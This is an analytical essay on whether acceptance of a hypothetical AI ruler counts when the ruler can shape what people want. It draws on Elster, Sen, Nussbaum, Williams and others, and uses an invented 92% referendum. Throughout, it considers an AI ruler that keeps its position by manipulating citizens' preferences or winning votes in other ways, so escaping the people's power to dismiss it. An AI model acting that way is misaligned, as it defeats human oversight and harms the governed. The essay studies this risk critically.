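# Does acceptance of an AI ruler count if the ruler can shape what people want?

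## What is a consent-based check on an AI ruler, and why might it fail?

An AI ruler is an AI system that holds final decision-making power over a population, whether or not people may formally remove it. No country has one, but some writers argue that people should hand their most important decisions to AI systems once the systems are good enough. Such a ruler might rule badly, so people could keep the power to dismiss it. This arrangement is a consent-based check. It makes the ruler's position depend on acceptance, which means people's continuing support for the ruler, as shown in votes, surveys or willing compliance.

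Elections put human rulers under the same kind of check, but an AI ruler could weaken it in a way that elections have mostly faced in milder forms. People judge a ruler partly by comparing what they get with what they want. An AI ruler far more capable than its subjects, with influence over their schools, news and workplaces, may be able to change what they want. People also adjust their wants to their circumstances without anyone prompting them. In either case, support could stay high while the quality of rule fell.

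### The case for handing over power

The most direct recent argument for handing decisions to AI is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) by Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics and the long-run future. He argues that developers could train AI systems to a degree of virtue that evolution never gave humans, that the systems will be much more intelligent than people, and that fast technological change will force hard decisions faster than people can make them. His case depends mostly on the systems' greater intelligence. If an AI system judges better than people do, it is usually right when they disagree, so a human veto makes decisions worse on average. He compares such a veto to letting a rank amateur overrule the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion.

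He does not want this to happen soon. He first wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, as well as stable preferences and a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. If the handover comes early, he wants a legal process, such as a constitutional convention, by which people could take power back. On the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation that hosted him as a visiting scholar, he discussed elected AI representatives (a "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model) and whether people should be able to reverse the handover at all. The blog post *In 100 years, do we want our current politicians running the show* makes a cruder case, using the example of a fictional robot adviser who has endless experience and no desires of her own.

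It can be consistent to oppose a human veto over an AI ruler's decisions while favouring a human power to take back all its authority, because dismissal requires less judgement than a veto does. An amateur who cannot tell a good move of Carlsen's from a bad one can still drop him from the team if he keeps losing, since anyone can read the score. But this defence works only if the player cannot alter the score. In politics, a good part of the score is whether people are getting what they want, so a ruler that can shape what they want can alter it.

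Governments have so far handed over much less than this. In April 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, systems that pursue goals with limited supervision, would deliver half of government services within two years. The prime minister says that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" (The National, *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, 2026). By late November the Cabinet had approved a strategy and 17 partners had joined, including Microsoft and Google Cloud (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). The official running an August workshop described AI's role more modestly: "Human leads, AI enables" (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). A finance company's technology chief thinks the target is reachable if it means AI-assisted services, but that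 problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas (Computer Weekly, *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*).

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made a chatbot named Diella a minister responsible for public tenders. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that he insisted the government was not delegating final decisions. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that a year later Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, and prosecutors were investigating the agency that built the system over alleged bid-rigging.

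### Consent and removal

John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) contains the classic argument that rulers need consent. Locke argued that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody may rule them without their agreement. In his view, they give a government power on trust and may replace it if it betrays that trust. He recognized that hardly anyone explicitly agrees to a government, but argued that people also consent tacitly by owning land in a territory, lodging there for a week, or travelling freely on its roads.

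In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper proposed a less demanding standard. He wanted political theory to stop asking who should rule and ask instead how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. His test separates governments that the ruled can remove without bloodshed, for instance by a general election, from those they can remove only by a successful revolution. The test does not require voters to be wise or the majority to be right, only that a mistake can be undone. Popper was arguing against Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule because they knew best. The modern argument for an AI ruler is likewise that whoever knows best should rule.

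Engel (2026) takes Popper's approach in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a democratic government stays legitimate only while the ruling party can lose the next election, and that knowing this is part of what makes its power legitimate. An AI ruler that faced regular, honest referendums would formally pass this test, but the procedure cannot guarantee that people would ever vote out a ruler that deserved to lose.

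### Three jobs that acceptance does

Acceptance can authorise a ruler, give people evidence of how well it rules, or discipline it. Acceptance of an AI ruler might serve one of these purposes without serving another.

To authorise a ruler is to give it a right to rule, much as a patient who signs a consent form gives the surgeon a right to operate. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) raise the political version of this issue by asking why Magistrate Smith may set bail conditions and Joe may not. They warn against using public opinion to answer the question. Drawing on the literature on Max Weber, the sociologist who tied authority to belief in it, they distinguish between whether people believe a power is legitimate and whether it is. They give the examples of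 Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct came out.

Acceptance is informative when it shows how well a ruler is doing. If a village council changes the bus timetable and half the village complains, the council learns something its planners missed. Stone and Mittelstadt grant that acceptance can serve as a rough heuristic, which works when public beliefs happen to match the facts.

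The third job, discipline, is to give the ruler a reason to rule well. A mayor mends the roads before an election because she wants to win it. Stone and Mittelstadt see the same pressure on firms, citing the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. This pressure could fail with an AI ruler. The threat of losing an election gives a system no reason to govern well if it doesn't aim to stay in office, and a system that does aim to stay could win votes in other ways.

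An experiment by Engel and colleagues offers evidence on which job people care about. Participants earned money at a tedious task, owed 30% of it in tax, and could pay for more influence over which of ten organisations received the tax. The more influence a regime gave them, the more they would pay to be in it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most of them also expected, correctly, that other people would pick recipients they found acceptable. Engel concludes that they valued influence mainly as a means to the result, although their willingness to pay could also suggest that they wanted to authorise the decision. The participants were mostly students and the stakes were small. If the finding holds more widely, many people would quite readily give up their say to a ruler that produced acceptable results, and they would have to rely on the other two jobs to learn when it stopped doing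 so.

### Why keeping a ruler is less than choosing one

David Hume attacked Locke's idea of tacit consent in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country, so staying doesn't show that he consents to its government. Hume compared this to claiming that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

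Unlike the passenger in Hume's example, people under a consent-based check have a vote, which is a real improvement. But a failure to dismiss, which means not using an available power to remove a ruler for whatever reason, falls well short of consent even when the vote is free. People may leave a ruler in place partly out of habit. Stone and Mittelstadt use "embeddedness" for people's tendency to stop re-examining an institution as it becomes part of daily life, and they expect automated decision systems to benefit from it. If the AI ruler runs the hospitals and the power grid, dismissing it may also mean a year of failures, and a person can reasonably put up with a mediocre ruler to avoid that. Finally, somebody has to organise the opposition, and each voter knows that a single vote almost never decides the outcome.

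The lack of any visible alternative is probably the most important of these reasons under an AI ruler. Suppose Hume's passengers may vote the captain out in mid-ocean, but nobody else aboard can navigate. They will keep him for that reason, whatever they think of him. After a few decades of AI rule, a country might similarly have very few people who had ever run a ministry. Some of these reasons for not acting are sensible whether or not the ruler deserves its place, so inaction is little evidence that it does.

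### The vote of 92%

In an invented case, a country hands final power to an AI ruler. Thirty years later it holds a referendum on whether to keep the ruler or return to human government, and 92% vote to keep it. The referendum is free by ordinary standards: the ballot is secret, the count is honest, opponents may campaign, nobody suffers for voting against the ruler, and the ruler will step down if it loses. Nobody younger than about 48 has lived as an adult under any other government.

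Four neighbours among the 92% might have voted for different reasons. The first is satisfied because the courts are quick and the water is clean, judged by standards she held before the ruler arrived. The second falsely believes that hospitals abroad are far worse, because the only comparisons he has seen use the ruler's own figures. He would vote differently if he knew the truth.

The third neighbour wants the ruler gone and hides it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means misstating what one wants, usually from fear or social pressure. His *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) is the standard account, and his 1991 article on the fall of the communist regimes in Eastern Europe shows how much falsification can conceal. Suppose each of ten people will protest openly once a certain share of the ten is already protesting. One needs nobody else, two need 20%,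 and the rest need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, which makes 10%, and nobody follows. If one of the two who needed 20% becomes slightly angrier, so that 10% is enough for her, she joins. That brings the share to 20%, which draws in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A regime that looked secure can therefore collapse when private opinion has barely changed.

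A secret ballot should solve this if voters trust its secrecy, because they can then vote no without needing others to join them. Some may doubt that their votes are secret if the ruler knows their purchases, messages and friendships, and could use these to guess how they voted.

The fourth neighbour's preferences have changed. Thirty years ago she would have hated having no human to argue with about a planning decision, and now she does not mind. Her new preference is an adaptive preference if it has adjusted to the options she has, typically without her noticing, and a shaped preference if another party changed it, on purpose or as a side effect of its own aims. Her vote is the hardest to interpret because she would still vote to keep the ruler if she knew everything and voted in perfect privacy, whereas better information would change the second neighbour's vote and real secrecy would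 change the third's. There may also be nothing wrong with her new preference, since people sometimes discover that a thing they dreaded is fine.

Put as an argument, the worry runs as follows.

1. A power to dismiss protects people from a bad ruler only if enough of them would use it when the ruler rules badly.
2. People use it only if they want something that the ruler is failing to give them.
3. An AI ruler with wide powers could change what people want, and people living under it would to some extent adapt their wants anyway.
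4. So an AI ruler could rule badly while most people wanted nothing that it failed to give them.
5. So the power to dismiss might not protect people from such a ruler, and their failure to use it would not show that they had no need to.

The second step holds only if wants include political ones, such as wanting to live under human government. Somebody whose material wants are all met might still vote against the ruler because she thinks nobody should rule for thirty years. But if political wants count, the ruler could change those too.

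A defender of AI rule has a stronger objection to the third and fourth steps. Every government shapes what its citizens want, through schools and national symbols for example, and few people conclude that elections are worthless. A critic has to reply that an AI ruler differs enough in degree to matter. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines power as one-way control: the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and values without their being able to do the same in return. Human rulers have rarely had such one-sided control, because their opponents are about as clever as they are and can influence opinion too. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) claims that theories of government have always presumed that rulers and ruled have comparable cognitive abilities, and that much in those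 theories depends on this. If this is right, the good record of elections comes from conditions that an AI ruler would remove. The record is then weaker evidence that a consent-based check would work on an AI ruler, though this doesn't show that the check would fail. How much a capable ruler could change people's wants is an empirical question, and the argument so far establishes only a possibility.

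The word "badly" raises a different problem. If ruling well just means giving people what they want, then a ruler that changes their wants until they are content rules well by definition, and the fourth step is false. Anyone who accepts that step needs another standard, which might be the wants people had before the ruler came, the wants they would have formed under different conditions, or a list of goods such as health and liberty that count whatever anyone wants. The old wants of the 8% who voted no are not the right standard merely because they survived, since a stubborn minority may be wrong.

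## What are adaptive preferences, and why do Elster, Sen and Nussbaum distrust them?

Philosophers and economists were arguing about people like the fourth neighbour, whose wants had changed, long before anyone proposed an AI ruler. They asked whether a want should count as much as usual when someone holds it only because she has had to make do. The best-known doubts come from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, the Indian economist Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. All three distrust such wants, but they disagree about what is wrong with them.

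### Elster's fox

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster made the fox his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which develops an argument from his essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). If all that matters is whether the fox gets what he wants, keeping him from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he can't have them, so it would be odd to defend his exclusion by pointing to his lack of interest.

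The fable is a slightly imperfect example because the fox is wrong about the grapes, and an adaptive preference need not involve a factual mistake. Elster illustrates the difference with an employee who misses a promotion. She might tell herself that her bosses fear her ability, which is wishful thinking. She might decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is an adaptive preference. Or she might rearrange her life to enjoy the leisure that a lower-ranking job allows, which is character planning, in which she deliberately changes what she wants.

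Character planning and adaptation can lead to the same want, but Elster distrusts only adaptation. In character planning, a person such as a Stoic or Buddhist who trains herself to want less notices her frustration, understands it and acts on a wish about what her wishes should be. Adaptation is a causal process that goes on "behind my back", in which something like a drive relieves the strain of having many wants one cannot satisfy. Elster thinks this drive tends to overshoot, leaving people wanting less than they could get. It also usually works by making people think less of what is out of reach, whereas character planning makes them think more of what is within reach.

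Learning also changes what people want, and Elster distinguishes it from adaptation by what happens when circumstances change back. Suppose a farm worker who prefers the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, his new preference should survive a return to the farm, but if he has only got used to the city, he will get used to the farm again. Elster thinks what people learn by trying something should count, and that the preferences of someone who knows both lives deserve more weight than those of someone who knows only one. He grants that the test is imperfect, because some addictions are irreversible too.

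He also separates adaptation, in which people's options shape their wants, from precommitment, in which people deliberately restrict their options because of what they already want. Some couples, for example, marry partly so that they can't leave each other on a whim. Elster draws on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world, in which subjects came to glorify their rulers after submitting to them, so their admiration doesn't explain why the rulers were in power. Likewise, a country that accepted an AI ruler because it admired the system differs from one that admires the system because it lives under it, though a survey might find the same approval in both.

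When someone else changes a person's wants, Elster calls it manipulation and condemns it separately, though he doubts that rulers can often do this on purpose. His subject is wants that people produce in themselves. So the fourth neighbour's new preference could be adaptive even if the ruler never tried to influence her.

### How to tell an adaptive want from any other

Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous, meaning roughly that they are not the person's own. He admits he can't define autonomy, so he offers signs of it. The simplest is freedom to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay in her village, and knows she is free to stay or leave, her wish to stay can't come from a lack of choice, though it may come from another bad process, such as addiction or fear. A weaker sign applies to people without that freedom. Someone who wants many things she can't get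 is evidently not in the habit of adjusting her wants to what she can get, so she probably didn't adjust her other wants either.

A third sign compares how a person ranks things before and after her options change. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of options, and write xP₁y if she strictly prefers x to y when her options are S₁, and xP₂y if she does so when they are S₂. Elster tentatively proposes that her preferences are autonomous only if there is no pair x and y for which

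xP₁y and yP₂x.

Elster allows a strict preference to fade into indifference, since there is little point in making fine distinctions between things one can't have. He also allows indifference to sharpen into a preference, but he doesn't allow a preference to reverse. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to switch that ranking when he gives up on grapes. In another of Elster's examples, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he would rather be a guard than either a prisoner or a free man. The camp has taken away his freedom and reversed his ranking of the two remaining options.

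The condition is not enough on its own, because learning can also reverse preferences. The farm worker who discovers that he likes the city has reversed his ranking for a good reason. A reversal is therefore grounds for suspicion, but someone still has to find out what caused it. Elster accepts this and concludes that "ethics needs history", because nobody can judge a want without knowing how it came about.

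### If wants adapt without limit

Elster criticises utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most total satisfaction. He tests it on the Industrial Revolution in Britain, comparing three states of the country: x, before industry; y, after it; and z, a richer industrial society whose wealth is more widely shared. Before industry, people want little and x suits them best. Industrialisation then raises their wants faster than it satisfies them. They now prefer y to x and z to y, and they are frustrated because they don't have z.

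Suppose, for illustration, that people with the old wants would get 10 units of satisfaction from x, 6 from y and 7 from z, while people with the new wants would get 2, 7 and 9. A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot say whether industrialisation was a mistake, because the old wants favour x over y and the new wants favour y over x. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would call it a mistake, because people's satisfaction fell from 10 in the old world to 7 in the new one. Elster thinks this is the wrong answer, or at least the wrong reason for it. He quotes Friedrich Engels's remark that the old life, however cosy, was "not worthy of human beings". He argues that gaining wants of one's own can be worth some loss of contentment, and that if it never were, a government could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

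The philosopher Richard Holton argues in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* that if people's wants adapted infinitely, any policy would satisfy them, so a theory that recommends satisfying people's wants couldn't recommend one policy over another. Real wants adapt only so far. Few people come to like hunger or chronic pain, so people's satisfaction can still help distinguish a good ruler from a very bad one. But it becomes a less reliable measure the more people adapt, and it is probably least reliable for detecting losses they can get used to, such as having less say in how they are ruled.

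Elster concedes that the industrial workers' frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, and that a utilitarian could reasonably ignore misery that rests on a false belief. He doubts that such hopes explain all of the frustration, but leaves the reader to judge. His argument also relies on the intuition that autonomy matters apart from happiness, which a determined utilitarian will reject. Others, such as Sandven (1999) in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, deny that adaptation and autonomy conflict.

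### Colburn's repair

Elster's weakest point is that he doesn't define autonomy. In his book, he treats wants as autonomous if they remain after excluding those that come from faulty processes. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replies that this is circular, because nobody can say which processes are faulty without already knowing what autonomy is.

The fault can't simply be that adaptation is unconscious, either. People rarely decide to become hungry, and nobody thinks that eating lunch shows a lack of autonomy. Colburn also considers the idea that a want is a person's own if she approves of it on reflection, and counters it with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife raised to be obedient doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she didn't feel that way. Her upbringing seems to have implanted the wish to be rid of her reluctance, so the reluctance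 may be more truly her own.

Colburn says autonomy "consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable", and then living accordingly. A person fails to decide for herself if her want is under covert influence, which means that its explanation is hidden from her and would stop being the explanation if she knew of it. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. The audience come out wanting ice cream and believe that they want it because it is nice. If they learned of the trick, they might still want ice cream, either because they do in fact like it or because they have a craving that they now resent. In neither case would the hidden advertisement still fully explain a want they sincerely hold.

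The employee who missed her promotion and now says the top job isn't worth having is a good test. Suppose a friend persuades her that she thinks so only because she didn't get it. She may realise that she still wants the job and lose her contempt for it. She may say that she knows this, and has decided to stop wanting the job because wanting it makes her miserable, which is character planning. Or she may say that she has looked at the hours and the travel and would turn the job down if they offered it tomorrow. In that last case, her preference has a new explanation that she can see, so Colburn no longer has a reason to object to it.

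The test gives sensible results here, and it explains why character planning is usually innocent, because a person who plans her character knows why her wants changed. But it has two weaknesses. People are good at finding reasons for what they already believe, so the hours and the travel may be excuses that she thought of on the spot. The test also clears many preferences that did come from adaptation. Many people know that they love their home town because they grew up there, and they love it no less for knowing. Somebody who says "I minded at first, but I got used to it" has explained her preference correctly, and she still has it. Colburn treats adaptive preferences as covert by nature, so he could say that hers isn't one, but then the category is narrower than it looked and leaves out many of the people Sen and Nussbaum worry about.

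### Sen and the widows of Singur

Sen came to the subject from the study of poverty, and he worries about how economists measure welfare. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that people who have long been poor or subordinate cut their desires to fit what seems possible and learn to take pleasure in "small mercies". He thinks this is a reasonable way to avoid constant disappointment, but it hides their deprivation from anyone who measures welfare by happiness or the satisfaction of desires. In his view, an underfed and overworked person is badly off even if she says she is content. He adds that unequal arrangements often survive because the people who lose from them come to support them, so it is a serious mistake to treat a lack of protest as evidence that there is nothing to protest about.

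Sen's best-known illustration comes from Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed health there in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, and Sen compared the answers of widows and widowers in several works of the 1980s. Of the widowers, 48.5% said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6% of the widowers and none of the widows.

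If the answers were accurate, the widows of a famine district were in surprisingly good health. Sen thinks it much more likely that they had come to expect little, since widows had a low position in rural Bengal. But the figures alone can't show this. They cover one area in one terrible year. Widowers often remarried and widows seldom did, so the remaining widowers may have been older or sicker. Some widows may have felt ill but thought it improper to say so, which would be closer to preference falsification than to adaptation. And a report about one's health expresses a belief rather than a preference, so the survey shows at most that people adapt their judgement of how they are doing, not that they adapt what they want.

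Sen's case is stronger when he compares what people say with independent facts. In 1987 there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 93 in India. He calculated that about 30 million more women would have been alive in India if it had had the African ratio of 102. His later article, *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), compared Indian states. Kerala had the longest life expectancy in the country and also the highest rates of reported illness, while Bihar had far shorter life expectancy and much less reported illness. People with better schooling and clinics seem to notice more of their health problems, so a government that relied on complaints would have sent its doctors to Kerala.

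Sen therefore proposes to judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. His examples include being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and early death, reading and writing, taking part in the life of the community and appearing in public without shame. Someone still has to decide how much each capability matters, for instance when weighing literacy against nutrition, but a capability still counts when a person stops asking for it.

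Sen also argues that people's perceptions influence what they get. He describes a household as a place where two people gain by cooperating but are in conflict over how to divide the gains. A person does worse in this bargain if she would be badly off should cooperation break down, if she attaches little value to her own well-being, or if others think she contributes little. Each of these effects can feed on itself, because whoever loses one bargain tends to get less education and a weaker position in the next. So a woman who has stopped thinking of her own interests gets a worse deal, and her adaptation also conceals how bad it is.

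### Nussbaum's brick carrier

Nussbaum shares Sen's distrust of reported satisfaction, and in *Women and Human Development* (2000) and *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001) she developed it through the lives of women she had met in India. Jayamma, in Kerala, spent decades carrying bricks on her head at a kiln, which paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. She didn't complain, because she took this to be how things were and would be. Vasanti, in Gujarat, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad but part of a woman's lot, and it hadn't occurred to her that she had rights he was violating. In a dry district of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been malnourished and without clean water, and had not thought of themselves as deprived until a government programme brought them together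 to discuss their situation. Afterwards they were more discontented, and demanded water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up, the women of Andhra Pradesh seem never to have formed the wish for something better. Vasanti did dislike being hit, and what she lacked was mainly the belief that she was entitled to anything else. Jayamma's case is a problem for Colburn's account. She knew that she put up with the pay because she couldn't change it, so if her case is troubling, covert influence can't be the reason.

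Nussbaum disagrees with Elster mainly because she thinks adaptation is often harmless. Small children may want to fly like birds, and they drop the wish without planning to. Someone who dreamed of being the world's greatest opera singer gradually comes to want something she can manage. Both have unconsciously fitted their wants to their possibilities, and both are probably better off for it. So the process can't distinguish them from Jayamma. Nobody is entitled to fly, but Nussbaum argues that Jayamma had adjusted to the loss of something every person is entitled to.

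This requires some account of what people are entitled to. Nussbaum offers a list of ten central capabilities, each of which a decent government should secure for everyone up to some threshold:

- life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachments
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and examine a plan for one's life
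- affiliation with others, on terms that allow self-respect
- a relationship with animals and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, both by taking part in politics and by holding property and work on equal terms

Sen has declined to fix such a list, preferring to leave the choice and weighting of capabilities to public discussion. Nussbaum holds that without a fixed list, a critic has no grounds to criticize a society where everyone has learned to be content with injustice.

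Nussbaum's list of capabilities sets out what people must be able to do, and leaves them free not to do it. A person who fasts for religious reasons could eat, so she has a capability that a starving person lacks. This makes the list less restrictive than it first looks, since a woman may choose a traditional life as long as she could have chosen another.

Nussbaum also gives weight to what people want. She thinks the list is supported by the fact that women who gain an education or an income of their own rarely want to give it up. This is close to Elster's test for learning, in which the new preference survives when the old situation returns. It supports the list but doesn't prove it, because people can become attached to almost any advantage once they have it, including ones that are on nobody's list.

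### What each would say about the 92%

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum give different reasons to distrust the vote to keep the AI ruler. Elster objects to the process by which people came to want something, Sen to the use of satisfaction as a measure of welfare, and Nussbaum to what people have come to accept. The case of the fourth neighbour, who no longer minds having no human to argue with about a planning decision, shows how much these reasons differ.

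Elster would ask how she came not to mind. She may have learned from years of dealing with the ruler that it was fairer than the old officials. She may have decided that the matter wasn't worth her anger. Or her anger may have faded because there was nobody to direct it at. His reversal test would require bringing the human officials back for several years to see whether she wanted them again, but the vote she has just cast prevents this.

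The 92% don't clearly pass Elster's test of freedom to do otherwise. They knew that a majority could keep or dismiss the ruler, but no single voter could. If this was the first referendum, they couldn't have dismissed the ruler during the thirty years in which their wants were forming, and those wants needn't change as soon as dismissal becomes possible. Elster would have had less reason for suspicion if there had been regular votes from the beginning instead of a single vote at the end.

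He would also want to know who voted which way, since people who have lived under both kinds of government are better informed. If two in five voters are old enough to have done so, a 92% result could mean that 80% of them and all the younger voters supported the ruler. That would be a different finding from 92% support in every age group, although the older voters have also had thirty years to get used to the ruler.

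She would probably pass Colburn's test if she can truthfully say that she got used to it. A neighbour would fail if her affection for the ruler would end once she recognised its cause, such as a long campaign of unnoticed persuasion.

Sen would be less interested in her history. He thinks the vote is a poor gauge of how well people live under the ruler, whatever their reasons for voting as they do. He would look instead at how long they live, how many children are underweight, who can read and who takes part in public life. If these were all good, he would not conclude that people were badly ruled just because some voters had adapted, and if they were bad, 92% would not reassure him. This check would require someone other than the ruler to collect the figures. Otherwise the country would be in the position of the second neighbour, who compares hospitals using numbers that the ruler supplies.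 Sen's account of bargaining adds a reason to expect decline. Even if the ruler responds to public pressure, people will find it hard to press for more when they think little of their own claims and their hospitals and power grid would fail without the ruler.

Nussbaum would ask what the neighbour can still do. If she could contest the planning decision but doesn't bother, she is like the person who fasts, and her indifference is her own affair. If nobody can contest it, she has adjusted to losing part of a central capability, control over her environment. A single vote in thirty years, with no say in between, would be very little political participation, so Nussbaum would probably object to the arrangement even if everyone were healthy, well informed and content, and had thought the question through before voting. Elster would not object to their preferences. Nussbaum's objection therefore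 covers cases that his does not, but it will persuade only those who already agree that people need a say in government even when they would rather not have one.

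## Does acceptance count when the ruler's own power produced it, or could have?

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum ask what a person's wants reveal about her life, which is a separate question from whether her support gives a ruler the right to rule. A patient's signature authorises an operation, but not if the surgeon drugged her into signing. An AI ruler that had changed its subjects' wants to win their support would resemble that surgeon, and one that could change them but never had would resemble a surgeon who has the drug but has not used it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that acceptance does not count if the ruler's power produced it. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree under a power they do not control, even if nobody uses it.

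### Legitimacy as belief

Max Weber wanted to explain why people obey. Fear and self-interest explain some obedience, but he thought lasting rule also depends on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". On this account, a government is legitimate if the people under it believe it has a right to command them.

Under Weber's definition, not all of the 92% who voted to keep the AI ruler add to its legitimacy. A voter who only wants to avoid a year of failing hospitals is weighing consequences, and the neighbour who hides her opposition is afraid, so neither counts. The neighbour who no longer minds having no human to argue with does count, if she has come to believe that the ruler has a right to decide. It doesn't matter how she came to believe this. Weber expected rulers to encourage such beliefs. He thought every highly privileged group develops a myth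 of its natural superiority, and the people beneath it accept the myth once power has been stable for long enough.

This works as an explanation of obedience, since a belief can make people obey regardless of what caused it, but it is doubtful as a way to judge a government. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, discusses an attempt by the philosopher Tamsin Shaw to use it that way. Weber thought that modern states are too large for their people to govern them, and Shaw replies that people still have a kind of power if the government responds to the values they profess. Political scientists often measure something similar when they compare public opinion with policy. But if 40% of people agree with a ruler's housing policy, the ruler can raise the figure to 80% by changing either the policy or what people want. Shaw suggests protecting people's values from manipulation, but Rossi objects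 that she doesn't explain how a follower of Weber could justify this, since Weber saw producing support as a normal part of ruling.

### Williams's test

Williams wanted a standard for judging governments that didn't depend on a prior moral theory, and he set one out in essays published after his death as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) examines these essays closely. Williams begins with what he calls the first political question, how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A tyrant can secure order by terrorising everyone, but people wanted order to escape that kind of treatment. Williams concludes that a state must offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power, and calls this the basic legitimation demand. Sparta offered none to the Helots, whom it had conquered and enslaved,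 so Williams regards its rule over them as a war within a state.

The justification has to make sense to the people who receive it, given their beliefs and culture, but it doesn't have to be liberal or democratic. A ruler that controls what makes sense to people could easily meet this demand, so Williams added the critical theory principle. It is named after critical theory, a tradition of social thought that studies how societies get people to accept their own subordination. Under this principle, "the acceptance of a justification does not count" if the coercive power in need of justification produced the acceptance. This rules out acceptance that a state gets only by brainwashing people through media it owns, because the state is then using its power to justify that power.

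Most cases are less clear than brainwashing, so in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) Williams proposed a test in which disadvantaged people question their own beliefs. Their reasoning might go like this.

1. We believe that our society is just.
2. We believe it because our instructors taught us so.
3. We trust the instructors because of their position, and we respect their position because we believe that our society is just.
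4. Have we any other way of checking whether the instructors are reliable?

If they have none, and there is a good explanation of why the instructors would teach this even if it were false, they have no reason to keep believing it. Williams makes the general point with a person who learns that she accepts a moral claim only because somebody's power made her accept it.

A 30-year-old voter in the country with the AI ruler might believe that the courts are fair because she learned it at school, where the ruler sets the syllabus, and read it in the ruler's annual report. If she has no other grounds, her belief fails the test. If she has also seen a friend win a case against the ruler, or has a cousin abroad whose similar case took four years longer, she has a reason that didn't come from the ruler's power. The word "sole" makes the test fairly easy to pass, since most people have some evidence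 of this kind.

The fourth neighbour's case is harder to test because nobody taught her a doubtful fact. Suppose the ruler justifies itself by saying that it gives people what they want. She can confirm from her own experience that it gives her what she now wants. But if the ruler changed those wants, it also changed the standard by which she judges the justification, and looking for better evidence won't help her. She would have to ask why she applies that standard, which is closer to the question Colburn asks about covert influence.

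Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, doubts that the test gives definite answers. On his reading, the test is whether people would still accept their rulers if the rulers had not used force or propaganda on them. If a state indoctrinated a citizen as a child, then in some possible histories without the indoctrination she rejects the state, and in others she still supports it. Nothing settles which history to compare with the real one. Newey also thinks the test rules out too much. Schools may force children to learn Boyle's law in physics, but this doesn't discredit the law or a pupil's acceptance of it.

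Newey is right about imagined histories. After thirty years of AI rule, nobody could know what people would have wanted after thirty years of some other government, which would also have shaped them. But the questions in *Truth and Truthfulness* are mostly about the evidence that people have now, so they avoid much of this difficulty. They also give the right answer about Boyle's law, because a pupil can squeeze a gas and measure it. Newey's further worry, that people decide who has been indoctrinated according to the politics they already hold, is harder to answer. The 8% who voted against the ruler would probably say that the 92% had been indoctrinated, and the 92% might say the same about them.

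### May power produce its own acceptance?

Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene defend Weber against Williams in *Can Power Be Self-Legitimating?* (2019), which Rossi describes in detail. They hold that a ruler can produce its own support and still be legitimate, but it must use coercion in ways that fit the community's values and the kind of legitimacy it claims, and its subjects must perceive that it does. A king who claims to rule by tradition and then abandons the traditions fails this standard. Greene argued in an earlier article that this kind of legitimacy is valuable because a country whose people believe in their government can be stable with little brutality or intimidation.

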